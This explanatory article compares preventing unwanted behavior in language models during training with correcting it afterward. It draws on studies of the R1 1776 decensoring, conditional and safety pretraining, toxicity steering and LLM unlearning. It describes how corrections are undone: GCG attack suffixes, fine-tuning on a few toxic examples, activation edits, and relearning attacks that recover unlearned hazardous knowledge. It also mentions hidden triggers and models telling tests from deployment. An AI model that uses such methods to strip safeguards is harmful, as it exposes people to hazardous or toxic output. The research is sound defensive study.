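# Why fixing an AI model's unwanted behavior after detection is often harder than preventing it

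## The claim and how to test it

Developers of AI language models often find out only after training that a model does something they did not intend. It may repeat private data, flatter its users, explain how to make a weapon or refuse to discuss well-known history. Developers can then train the model further, edit it directly or put filters around it. These are all forms of late correction, which means any measure taken to stop a model from showing a behavior it has already learned. Prevention means any measure taken before or during learning so that the model never acquires the behavior. Some safety researchers argue that late correction is worse because it takes more resources, achieves less and doesn't last as long.

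DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons in writing before it answers, declined to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In 2025, the search company Perplexity tried to remove this censorship. According to *R1dacted* (2025), it identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. According to the model card for the retrained model, *R1 1776*, it passed a test of more than 1,000 sensitive questions, graded by human annotators and other language models. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined a 70-billion-parameter version both at full numerical precision and after quantization, a routine compression that stores each number in the model with fewer bits. The full-precision form refused no topics, but the compressed form refused ten clusters of them. Perplexity's own commercial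 service ran the compressed form, so customers encountered censorship that the company's tests had missed. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

One case cannot establish a rule, and software engineering shows that even a sensible, popular rule can be poorly tested. Programmers have long believed that an error takes far more effort to fix the longer it stays in a project. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to one 1981 book and its related works. They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to fix errors later. All 171 teams used the same development method, which may limit the finding, and a neural network is very different from a program that people can read line by line.

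### How a language model learns, and where developers can step in

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. The weights start out random. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Because the model's behaviors come from this process rather than from handwritten code, developers can't remove one by deleting it from a file.

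In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeats this exercise over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Next, in fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that score well on that prediction. In some areas, such as mathematics, an automatic check can replace the human judgment.

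Pretraining is much larger than the stages that follow it. The Allen Institute for AI has published unusually complete records of both for its Olmo 3 models. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion for everything from fine-tuning onward, a ratio of about 130 to 1. For the 32-billion-parameter version, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining, including two short stages at its end, and about 9 days for the rest, with a total computing cost of $2.75 million. Olmo 3 is modest compared with leading systems, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

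Developers can prevent unwanted behavior at any stage of training. They can filter or rewrite the pretraining text, drop bad examples from a fine-tuning set, or change a reward before the model has trained on it. Late correction can also use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the technique alone does not determine whether a measure is prevention or correction. That depends on whether the model has already learned the behavior. Cleaning a fine-tuning set is prevention even if pretraining ended months ago, while using human feedback to reduce abusive language the model picked up from the web is late correction.

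### Four meanings of "harder"

If "harder" means more expensive, the claim that late correction is harder than prevention is often false. Retraining on 40,000 prompts costs far less than a new pretraining run, and prevention requires screening trillions of tokens, which also removes some useful text along with the bad. The claim becomes plausible only if the cost of correction includes everything needed to match what prevention would have achieved, which in the worst case means starting again from random weights.

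"Harder" can also mean that, for the same effort, late correction leaves the unwanted behavior appearing more often, or the model loses more of its useful abilities. Or the correction may work just as well on the day of release but come undone more easily, through compression, further training for an innocent purpose, or a deliberate attack. R1-1776 is an example of a correction that came undone. This meaning matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights, their developers cannot recall them, and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, their safeguards are easier to remove. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard holds when someone with the weights trains the model further or alters its internals.

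Finally, a correction may be harder to verify. Developers who kept certain material out of the training data can at least inspect the data, although filters miss things, whereas those who corrected the model afterward have to rely on testing it. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and the same international report adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment.

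A correction can take little effort and work at first but still be fragile, so a study that measures only one of the four properties supports only that part of the claim.

### Suppression and removal

Much of the disagreement is about what a successful correction should leave behind. Suppression stops a behavior from appearing but leaves what produces it in the model. Removal makes the model like one that never learned the behavior, in its outputs, its internals and how fast it relearns the behavior. A latent trace is anything left in a corrected model that lets the old behavior be triggered, read out or quickly relearned.

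The most precise versions of this distinction come from work on unlearning, which is late correction meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or the influence of particular data. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) compare the unlearned model, whose outputs are distributed as $p_u$, with an ideal model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, whose outputs are distributed as $p^*$. The goal is to minimize the distance $D(p_u, p^*)$. This is demanding because the unlearned model must match the ideal one on everything it should still know as well as on what it should have lost. But the distance measures only outputs, and two models that give the same answers today could still differ in how quickly a little training brings the old knowledge back.

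Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, also consider the model's internals and rank the possible outcomes from weakest to strongest. In the weakest, the model no longer produces the material under standard prompts. In a stronger outcome, its internal representation of the material is weaker but partly recoverable. In the strongest, which they call true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained without the data. They do not treat true forgetting as necessary for every purpose. Suppressing the output may be enough to keep ordinary users from extracting copyrighted passages word for word, but it is not enough to keep an attacker who holds the weights from recovering knowledge useful for a weapon.

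Four measurements help to tell suppression from removal.

- Behavior on ordinary prompts. Testers ask everyday questions and count the bad answers. Most corrections aim at this result, and suppression and removal look the same here.
- Behavior on prompts that may trigger it. A trigger is a feature of the input that switches a behavior on. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, worked with models that had trained on insecure computer code. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to format the answer as a piece of code. Some corrected models passed the plain version and failed the other. Testers can only try the triggers they think of, so a clean result is weak evidence that none exists.
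- What a probe can read inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to test what information they hold. A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is different from showing that the model acts on it. A well-behaved model may need to recognize harmful text in order to decline it.
- Relearning cost, the amount of further training needed to bring a removed behavior or piece of knowledge back. Suppose a corrected model needs $n_c$ examples to regain the behavior and a model that never had it needs $n_0$ to acquire it. A ratio $n_c/n_0$ near 1 is what removal predicts. A ratio far below 1 points to a latent trace.

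The last three measurements mean little without comparison to a model that never learned the behavior. Any model may give bad answers to a strange prompt, a probe may find the same information in any model, and models can learn some behaviors quickly even if they never had them before. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also gave several of their trigger prompts to models with no further training and to models trained on secure code.

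### What a fair comparison needs

A clean test of the claim would hold the model, the data and the amount of corrective training fixed and change only the timing. One copy of the model would get the corrective examples before or during training on the bad ones, and another would get them afterward. A third, the control, would never be trained on the bad examples. The researchers would apply all four measurements to each copy and repeat the test several times, because training involves chance. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting conditions. Under one test prompt, some never showed the unwanted behavior and others showed it in up to 90% of answers.

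Few studies come near this standard, partly because of the expense. At the price of Olmo 3, three full training runs would cost more than $8 million before any repeats. Most developers also publish neither their training data nor the intermediate versions of their models, so outsiders cannot go back to the point before a behavior appeared. Ettinger and colleagues released both for Olmo 3, so such experiments are possible on at least one family of models.

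Even with money and access, the effect of timing is hard to isolate. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples moves the weights, fell to about a tenth of its peak over Olmo 3's pretraining, so the same thousand examples would move the model less at the end than near the peak. Some measures used at one end of training also have no counterpart at the other. For example, deleting a document before pretraining involves no corrective training, so there is no amount of training for a later fix to match.

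*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing timing alone. The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and introduced the same safety measures at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. These measures included rewriting harmful pages to explain the danger and adding examples of polite refusal. The earliest start did not always produce the safest model. Starting later also meant fewer safety examples in total, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, though they note that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data. A bigger limitation here is that the delayed models read only text rated as safe until the measures began. The experiment therefore compares earlier prevention with later prevention, and no model in it first learns a behavior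 from harmful text and then has it corrected.

Other studies have a control model but don't use the same technique for prevention and repair. The *Deep Ignorance* (2025) collection contains a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, versions trained on filtered text, and the unfiltered model with safeguards added afterward. Filtering and the added safeguards are different techniques, so a difference in their results could come from the technique as well as the timing. In the R1-1776 case, the closest thing to a control is Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, from which the 70-billion-parameter version descends. Llama answered questions on the censored topics, but it also lacks the reasoning training that came later. Evidence about the general claim therefore has to come from many comparisons, each with its own confound.

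### Prevention needs to know what to prevent

The simplest objection to the comparison is that prevention requires knowledge developers often lack. They can filter out only the hazards they have thought of. They learn of others by detecting them in a finished model, when it is too late to prevent them in that model. David Collingridge described the same problem for technology in general in 1980, arguing that the need for a change is hard to see early on and that the change has become expensive by the time the need is obvious.

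OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality but scored answers with creature metaphors too highly. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", but the habit had also spread to answers without it. After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data to prevent the habit in later training. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so OpenAI suppressed the habit in Codex, its coding tool, with a written instruction that discourages mentioning goblins. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

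The objection also affects how to read the evidence. Behaviors that developers foresaw and prevented leave few published cases, while those that reach late correction are disproportionately ones that nobody expected or whose source was hard to find. Late correction may look worse partly because it is used on harder problems. The objection also implies that prevention is possible only for some behaviors. A developer can decide before pretraining to leave out instructions for growing dangerous pathogens, but when a behavior is the side effect of a reward that seemed harmless, the first model to show it will need late correction.

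## Toxic text and personal data in pretraining

Web pages contain insults, threats and people's home addresses, and a model that learns to predict web pages also learns to produce such text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early direct comparison of preventing this problem and correcting it late. Some models received feedback on their training text throughout pretraining, and others only toward the end. Each model had 124 million weights and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The smaller Olmo 3 model has over 50 times as many weights and was trained on over 1,700 times as many tokens.

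Automatic scorers, not people, judged the training text on three tasks, despite the paper's title. For toxicity, a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal data, a detector counted items such as names, email addresses and credit card numbers per character of text. For computer code, a program counted violations of Python's standard style guide. After training, the researchers generated 4,096 passages from each model and averaged their scores, with lower scores being better. They used the same scorers for training and testing, so a model could have done well partly by fitting a scorer's quirks.

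### Conditional training

Korbak and colleagues tried five ways to use the scores during pretraining. Conditional training gave the best balance of safety and ability.

1. Split each document $x$ into segments $x^1, \dots, x^n$, which are sentences in prose and lines in code.
2. Give each segment a score $R(x^i)$, which is higher for more acceptable text.
3. Put a control token $c^i$ in front of the segment. It is a "good" token if $R(x^i)$ reaches a threshold $t$ and a "bad" token if it does not.
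4. Train the model to predict the labeled text in the ordinary way.
5. To generate text, start the model with the "good" token.

Standard pretraining maximizes $\log \pi_\theta(x)$, the log of the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a document. Conditional training maximizes

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n),$$

so only the labels are new. In a later doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the result with Bayes' rule: $p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto p(x)\,p(\text{good} \mid x)$. The model learns what web text is like, $p(x)$, and the "good" token shifts its output toward the text that the scorer would label good.

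The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional pretraining, about 13 times lower. The conditional model lost little ability, averaging 71.4 points on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 72.1 for the standard model. Plain filtering, which kept only the best-scoring documents and repeated them to fill the token budget, also lowered toxicity and did better on code style than conditional pretraining.

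Filtering keeps bad text away from a model, whereas conditional training teaches the model to predict that text and associate it with a label, such as a "bad" token. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) tested conditional training. In replies to comments on their LessWrong summary of the paper, the researchers reported that their models tend to write toxic text when started with the "bad" token, though not every time, because the threshold was strict and only about 5% of sentences counted as good. The token is therefore a built-in trigger for toxic text. Conditional training happens early enough to count as an alternative to late correction, but it is closer to suppressing the behavior than to removing it.

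### Timing and dose

To test late correction, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and used feedback for the rest. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order. The personal data score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for about the last half (1.66 billion tokens), and 0.0023 with feedback for about the last tenth.

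The paper is inconsistent about how many tokens were used in the run that produced the 0.0023. The results section gives 3.3 billion, which would be the entire training budget. The description of the experiment gives 300 million, and the figure captions give 330 million, which fits a run that began after 90% of 3.32 billion tokens had been used. The 3.3 billion figure is probably an error or a count of all the tokens the model had been trained on. The researchers also say that early feedback was two to three times as effective on personal data as this short late run, but the two scores differ by a factor of only 1.8.

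The early models also held up better against red-teaming, a deliberate search for prompts that provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, another language model wrote new prompts modeled on the most successful ones so far. On personal data, the model with feedback throughout training needed ten rounds to reach the score that a late-corrected model had after one, though its score was still rising when the search ended.

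The models that received feedback earlier did better, but these results do not show that timing was the reason. The model with feedback throughout training received twice as much as one corrected over the last half and ten times as much as one corrected over the last tenth. If only the amount of feedback mattered, the three personal-data scores would still rank in the same order. Korbak and colleagues write that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives. An appendix compares equal amounts of feedback by giving it to one model in the first half of training and to another in the second half. But the first model then spends the second half imitating unlabeled web text, including toxic sentences, so the comparison instead tests whether the effect of early feedback survives later exposure to such text.

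Models that started conditional training late were also at a disadvantage because they had to learn two tokens they had never seen. Their performance fell noticeably for about the first 100 million tokens of that training, nearly a third of the shortest run. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the researchers could not get it to match ordinary fine-tuning in their setup.

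The experiment used 10% of the training budget for late correction, which developers rarely do. The researchers cite fine-tuning projects that used between 0.1% and 1.6%. In ordinary practice, then, the gap between prevention and correction may be even wider than they found. But that wider gap would reflect how little training developers devote to correction, not whether a learned behavior resists correction when they devote more. Prevention may also not need as large a share of training as the experiment gave it. Korbak's thesis mentions follow-up work that got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data.

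In the LessWrong post, the researchers call their preferred explanation the Fresh Start Hypothesis, which holds that learning a desirable behavior is easier than forgetting an undesirable one. They say they lack strong evidence for it. The thesis also makes a more cautious claim than the paper, that feedback from the start "tends to be more effective" than feedback in supervised fine-tuning alone.

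### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that deleting harmful pages, the obvious form of prevention, can backfire. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights and rated the training text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. They then had a language model rewrite the pages that scored 1 to 3. One page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and they turned those dialogues into "moral education" articles about why such requests are wrong.

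Every model then received the same chat training, which included examples of refusal. Afterward, they all refused nearly every harmful request, regardless of their pretraining data. Maini and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless math problems, and tested them on harmful requests again. The model pretrained on unfiltered text now complied with 38.8% of the requests, and the model pretrained on only the safest pages complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages brought the rate down to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1% and the articles to 20.0%.

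Deleting the harmful pages therefore made the model slightly easier to misuse. This is probably because filtering can keep a model from learning to write insults but can't teach it to refuse a request for help with fraud. Refusing is a skill, and a model that follows instructions will follow harmful ones too unless it has learned to tell them apart. Filtering out dangerous knowledge is different, because a model that lacks the knowledge can give little help even when it complies.

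In the full recipe, Maini and colleagues also inserted a special warning token at about 5% of the positions in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict it wherever harm was likely. While the model is writing, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and throws out the half after which the warning token is most probable. With this addition, the model complied with 8.4% of harmful requests after the mathematics training.

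Models trained on the warning tokens in pretraining complied with about 8% of requests, compared with about 30% for models that were given the tokens only in fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not eliminate what a model learned in pretraining. The dose objection applies here too, because pretraining contains far more tagged text than fine-tuning does, and the early models also saw some tagged examples again in fine-tuning. Part of the gap probably comes from the rewritten text, since the 8% matches the result for the full recipe, which includes that text, while the late models had standard pretraining.

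### Starting earlier or later

Sam and colleagues varied when this same recipe began, and also trained a fourth model only on safe text throughout. They tested all four models with SafeBeam and with ordinary decoding, in which the model draws each token from its ten most probable candidates.

Under ordinary decoding, the safest base models (those fresh from pretraining) were the ones whose safety measures began after 20% or 60% of the tokens. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting partway through was also best after chat and safety training. With SafeBeam, starting at the very beginning was best, both for base models and after chat training. SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the warning token, so an early start probably helps by giving the model more practice.

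Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics to test how long their safety would last. In the abstract, they recommend starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining and report that the benefits are clearest after this fine-tuning. Their plotted results favor an earlier start. Under ordinary decoding, the models that began at 0% or 20% kept their safety best, with 20% slightly ahead, and under SafeBeam the 0% start again did best. The 60% start looked good at the end of pretraining but less good after fine-tuning.

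The ranking was different again for attacks using GCG, an algorithm that searches for a nonsense string that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary decoding. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted the attacks much better than the 0% model or the safe-only model.

Probes of the models' internal activations did separate safe from harmful text more accurately the earlier the measures began, especially when the recipe included warning tokens. The model trained on rewritten pages from the start also retained more knowledge than the safe-only model, scoring 12.7% against 6.0% on TriviaQA, a test of general facts. Averaged over seven tests of ability, the difference was much smaller, 37.2% against 36.1%.

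The evidence against pure deletion is fairly consistent across the two papers, but they are not independent, because they share several authors, a model design and most of their data. The ranking of start times is less certain. Sam and colleagues' error ranges for ordinary decoding come from sampling a model five times, so they don't include chance differences between pretraining runs. Such a difference could account for a modest advantage of starting at 20% rather than 0%.

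### When toxic training data helps

The safe-only models suggest that some exposure to harmful text is useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using toxic text without rewriting or labeling it. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They trained two models at each proportion of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% of the total.

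The models wrote more toxic text the more 4chan data their pretraining included, at least up to 20%. Li and colleagues tried to reduce this toxicity with steering, which adjusts a model's activations as it writes and leaves its weights unchanged. They found the directions in the activations that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activations along them toward the harmless side. Surprisingly, with steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan rose to 10%, and climbed again beyond that. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers.

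The table compares the clean models with those trained on 10% 4chan data. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 on two sets of test prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise in loss shows how much the correction worsened those predictions.

| Correction | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
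|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

At any given steering strength, the models pretrained on 4chan data were less toxic than the clean models. Their loss was often higher, though, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan models and strong steering of the clean models gave about the same loss. At those settings, the 4chan models were far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but had no advantage on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO results are more convincing because toxicity fell on both tests and the loss hardly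 changed. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the benefit was slight, from 39.3 to 37.6 on ToxiGen.

Li and colleagues explain the effect by how a model stores concepts. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share directions in its activations. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, as a vector of length 1, they define its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

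An entanglement value near 0 means that a feature's direction barely overlaps with any other feature's, while a value near 1 means that it almost aligns with another's, so changing one also changes the other. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and they became less so as the researchers added examples. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text would represent toxicity less distinctly, and correcting its toxicity would also damage other behavior. The evidence from the real models is weaker. Toxicity probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the models with the most 4chan data, although probes on more of the individual components were very accurate.

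This result counts against the simplest version of the claim that prevention is better. Models exposed to toxic text and then corrected were less toxic than models with a clean start, even when the clean models received the same correction. But this advantage depends on the correction, steering, which anyone who runs the weights can leave out. Without it, the 4chan models are more toxic than the clean ones. Under a GCG attack with no steering, both kinds of model gave harmful answers at least 80% of the time. With strong steering, the rate was 38.5% for the 4chan models and 46% for the clean ones.

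### Whether the toxicity comes back

A correction that changes the weights is harder to leave out, but further training may undo it. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) measured this for five detoxification methods in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. After correcting each model, they fine-tuned it on just ten of the toxic examples that the correction had targeted.

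Two of the methods, DPO and negative preference optimization (NPO), make toxic continuations less probable. The other three work on the model's activations. RMU pushes the activations for toxic text in random directions, and circuit breakers aim to cut the internal pathways that lead to harmful output. The researchers' own method, REPO, uses pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the two kinds of continuation from the activations at each token, and trains the language model to make that impossible. A second objective keeps the language model's predictions on harmless text close to what they were. REPO thus tries to remove the information that a probe would detect.

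The next table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before any correction, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma-2B, a small Google model, scored 0.486.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium: corrected | GPT-2 Medium: after ten toxic examples | Gemma-2B: corrected | Gemma-2B: after ten toxic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
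| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

Training on ten examples reversed 46% of DPO's reduction in toxicity on GPT-2 Medium and 29% of REPO's. On Gemma-2B, it reversed 25% and 15%, respectively. Late correction with REPO therefore kept most of its effect, which is better than the reputation of such methods would suggest, but it did not remove the toxic behavior. A separate attack on GPT-2 Medium needed no training. It cancelled the average difference between the corrected model's activations and the original's, which raised REPO's toxicity score from 0.206 to 0.308.

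Training on harmless text had much less effect. After 1,000 nontoxic examples, REPO's score on GPT-2 Medium went from 0.206 to 0.207 and DPO's from 0.224 to 0.237. This looks milder than the damage that training on mathematics problems did to refusals in Maini and colleagues' experiments. But the nontoxic examples came from the same dataset used for the correction, so they may have reinforced it.

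The rebound in toxicity after ten toxic examples may partly reflect new learning rather than a latent trace. Two of the corrected models, GPT-2 Medium with circuit breakers and Gemma-2B with RMU, ended up more toxic than they had been before correction, so the ten examples seem to have done more than restore the earlier behavior. The clean Olmo-1B models that Li and colleagues trained could serve as the missing control, since their training data contained almost no toxic text.

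## Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Facts provide a clearer test than toxicity of whether hidden traces remain in a model after correction. No model can infer an invented person's birthplace, so if a corrected model outputs that birthplace after training on text that omits it, the model must have retained it.

Developers use unlearning to try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model without the cost of retraining it from scratch. They may do this because the model can help with weapons or hacking, or because people invoke the right to erasure in European data protection law.

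Two tests are common in this research. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on this material, then try to make it forget some of the authors.

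### Three unlearning methods

The developer starts with two datasets. The forget set $D_f$ holds what the model should lose, and the retain set $D_r$ holds what it should keep, often from a neighboring subject. Training minimizes a combined loss

$$L = L_f + \lambda L_r,$$

where $L_f$ falls as the model forgets, $L_r$ rises as it loses retained material, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. For $L_r$, developers commonly use either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for predictions that differ from the original model's.

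Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. It minimizes

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

the average log probability that the model gives to the unwanted answer $y$ after the question $x$. A logarithm can fall forever, so the objective never tells training to stop, and a long run can wreck the model.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), one of the detoxification methods above, slows this process down by comparing the model with its original version, $\pi_{ref}$:

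$$L_{NPO} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, differentiating the loss gives the gradient ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when both models give the answer the same probability, and approaches 0 as the answer becomes improbable. NPO therefore makes smaller and smaller updates on examples it has already suppressed.

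Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of its answers. It picks a random direction $u$ and trains the model so that, at a chosen layer, forget-set text produces activations close to $cu$, where $c$ sets their size:

$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \in D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x_f) - cu\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r \in D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{ref}(x_r)\right\|^2.$$

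The first term scrambles the activations that later layers receive when the forbidden topic comes up. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps activations for retained text close to those of the original model.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, compared the side effects of unlearning methods on Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million weights that had memorized texts such as software licenses. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity on text outside the forget set rose from 191 to 10,199 after gradient ascent, 491 after NPO and 285 after RMU. RMU had the smallest side effects of the three, but it barely reduced the model's recall of the memorized texts.

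Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge and RMU as an attempt to suppress it. They add that neither theory nor direct evidence shows that gradient ascent removes anything.

### Recovery after further training

Three papers from 2024 cast doubt on the early successes. In one, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues restored unlearned capabilities using methods that included editing a model's activations. In another, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then trained it on general descriptions of the characters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then reproduced the passage, although the descriptions did not contain it.

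Deeb and Roger designed a more careful test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible, unlearned both, retrained the model on one part and tested it on the other. The retraining data did not supply the tested answers, so any large improvement had to come from knowledge still in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recovery rates in this test were above 88%.

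Xiao and colleagues ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining on 80% of the forget set and testing on the other 20%. Besides RMU, they used MLP Breaking, which makes part of each layer give outputs unrelated to its original ones. The last two rows of the table add the defenses CIR and MCU, explained below. "Years" is a set of questions about the dates of 20th-century events. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

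| Method | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: retrained | Biology: unlearned | Biology: retrained | Years: unlearned | Years: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

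The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on years. Retraining therefore restored about 90% of the points lost to RMU on cybersecurity and about 62% of those lost on biology.

Recovery was much smaller in other experiments. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained a different model, Zephyr-7B, on hazardous biology documents that the unlearning had not used. After 125 updates, the RMU version scored 34.8% and the NPO version 36.4%, while the model without unlearning scored 65.4%. The two studies used different models, data and training settings, so neither gives a general recovery rate. Together they suggest that how well unlearning lasts depends heavily on how hard someone tries to reverse it.

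### Recovery from harmless data

Retraining a model on harmless material can restore knowledge it had unlearned. According to Yoon and colleagues, Deeb and Roger undid the unlearning of business questions by training on subjects such as chemistry. In tests with a later benchmark, BLUR, training data revived more knowledge the closer its topic was to the forgotten one. However, those tests trained for a fixed number of passes through each dataset, so models received more updates from larger datasets. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of updates, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

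Yoon and colleagues then tested whether sentence form mattered more than topic. They took a Llama-2-7B model trained on the TOFU authors and made it unlearn ten of them. Next, they trained some copies on other questions about those ten authors, with their names included, and other copies on full-name questions about different authors. When asked for the ten authors' full names, the second group of copies recovered more of them, even though its new training data did not contain those names. In one comparison after unlearning by gradient ascent, a few updates on full-name questions about different authors restored names that many updates on questions about the ten authors had not.

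Yoon and colleagues' result is hard to explain as new learning, because a question about an author from Taipei doesn't reveal the name of one from Kuwait. The result also shows why keeping the forbidden topic out of later training data isn't enough to protect an unlearned model.

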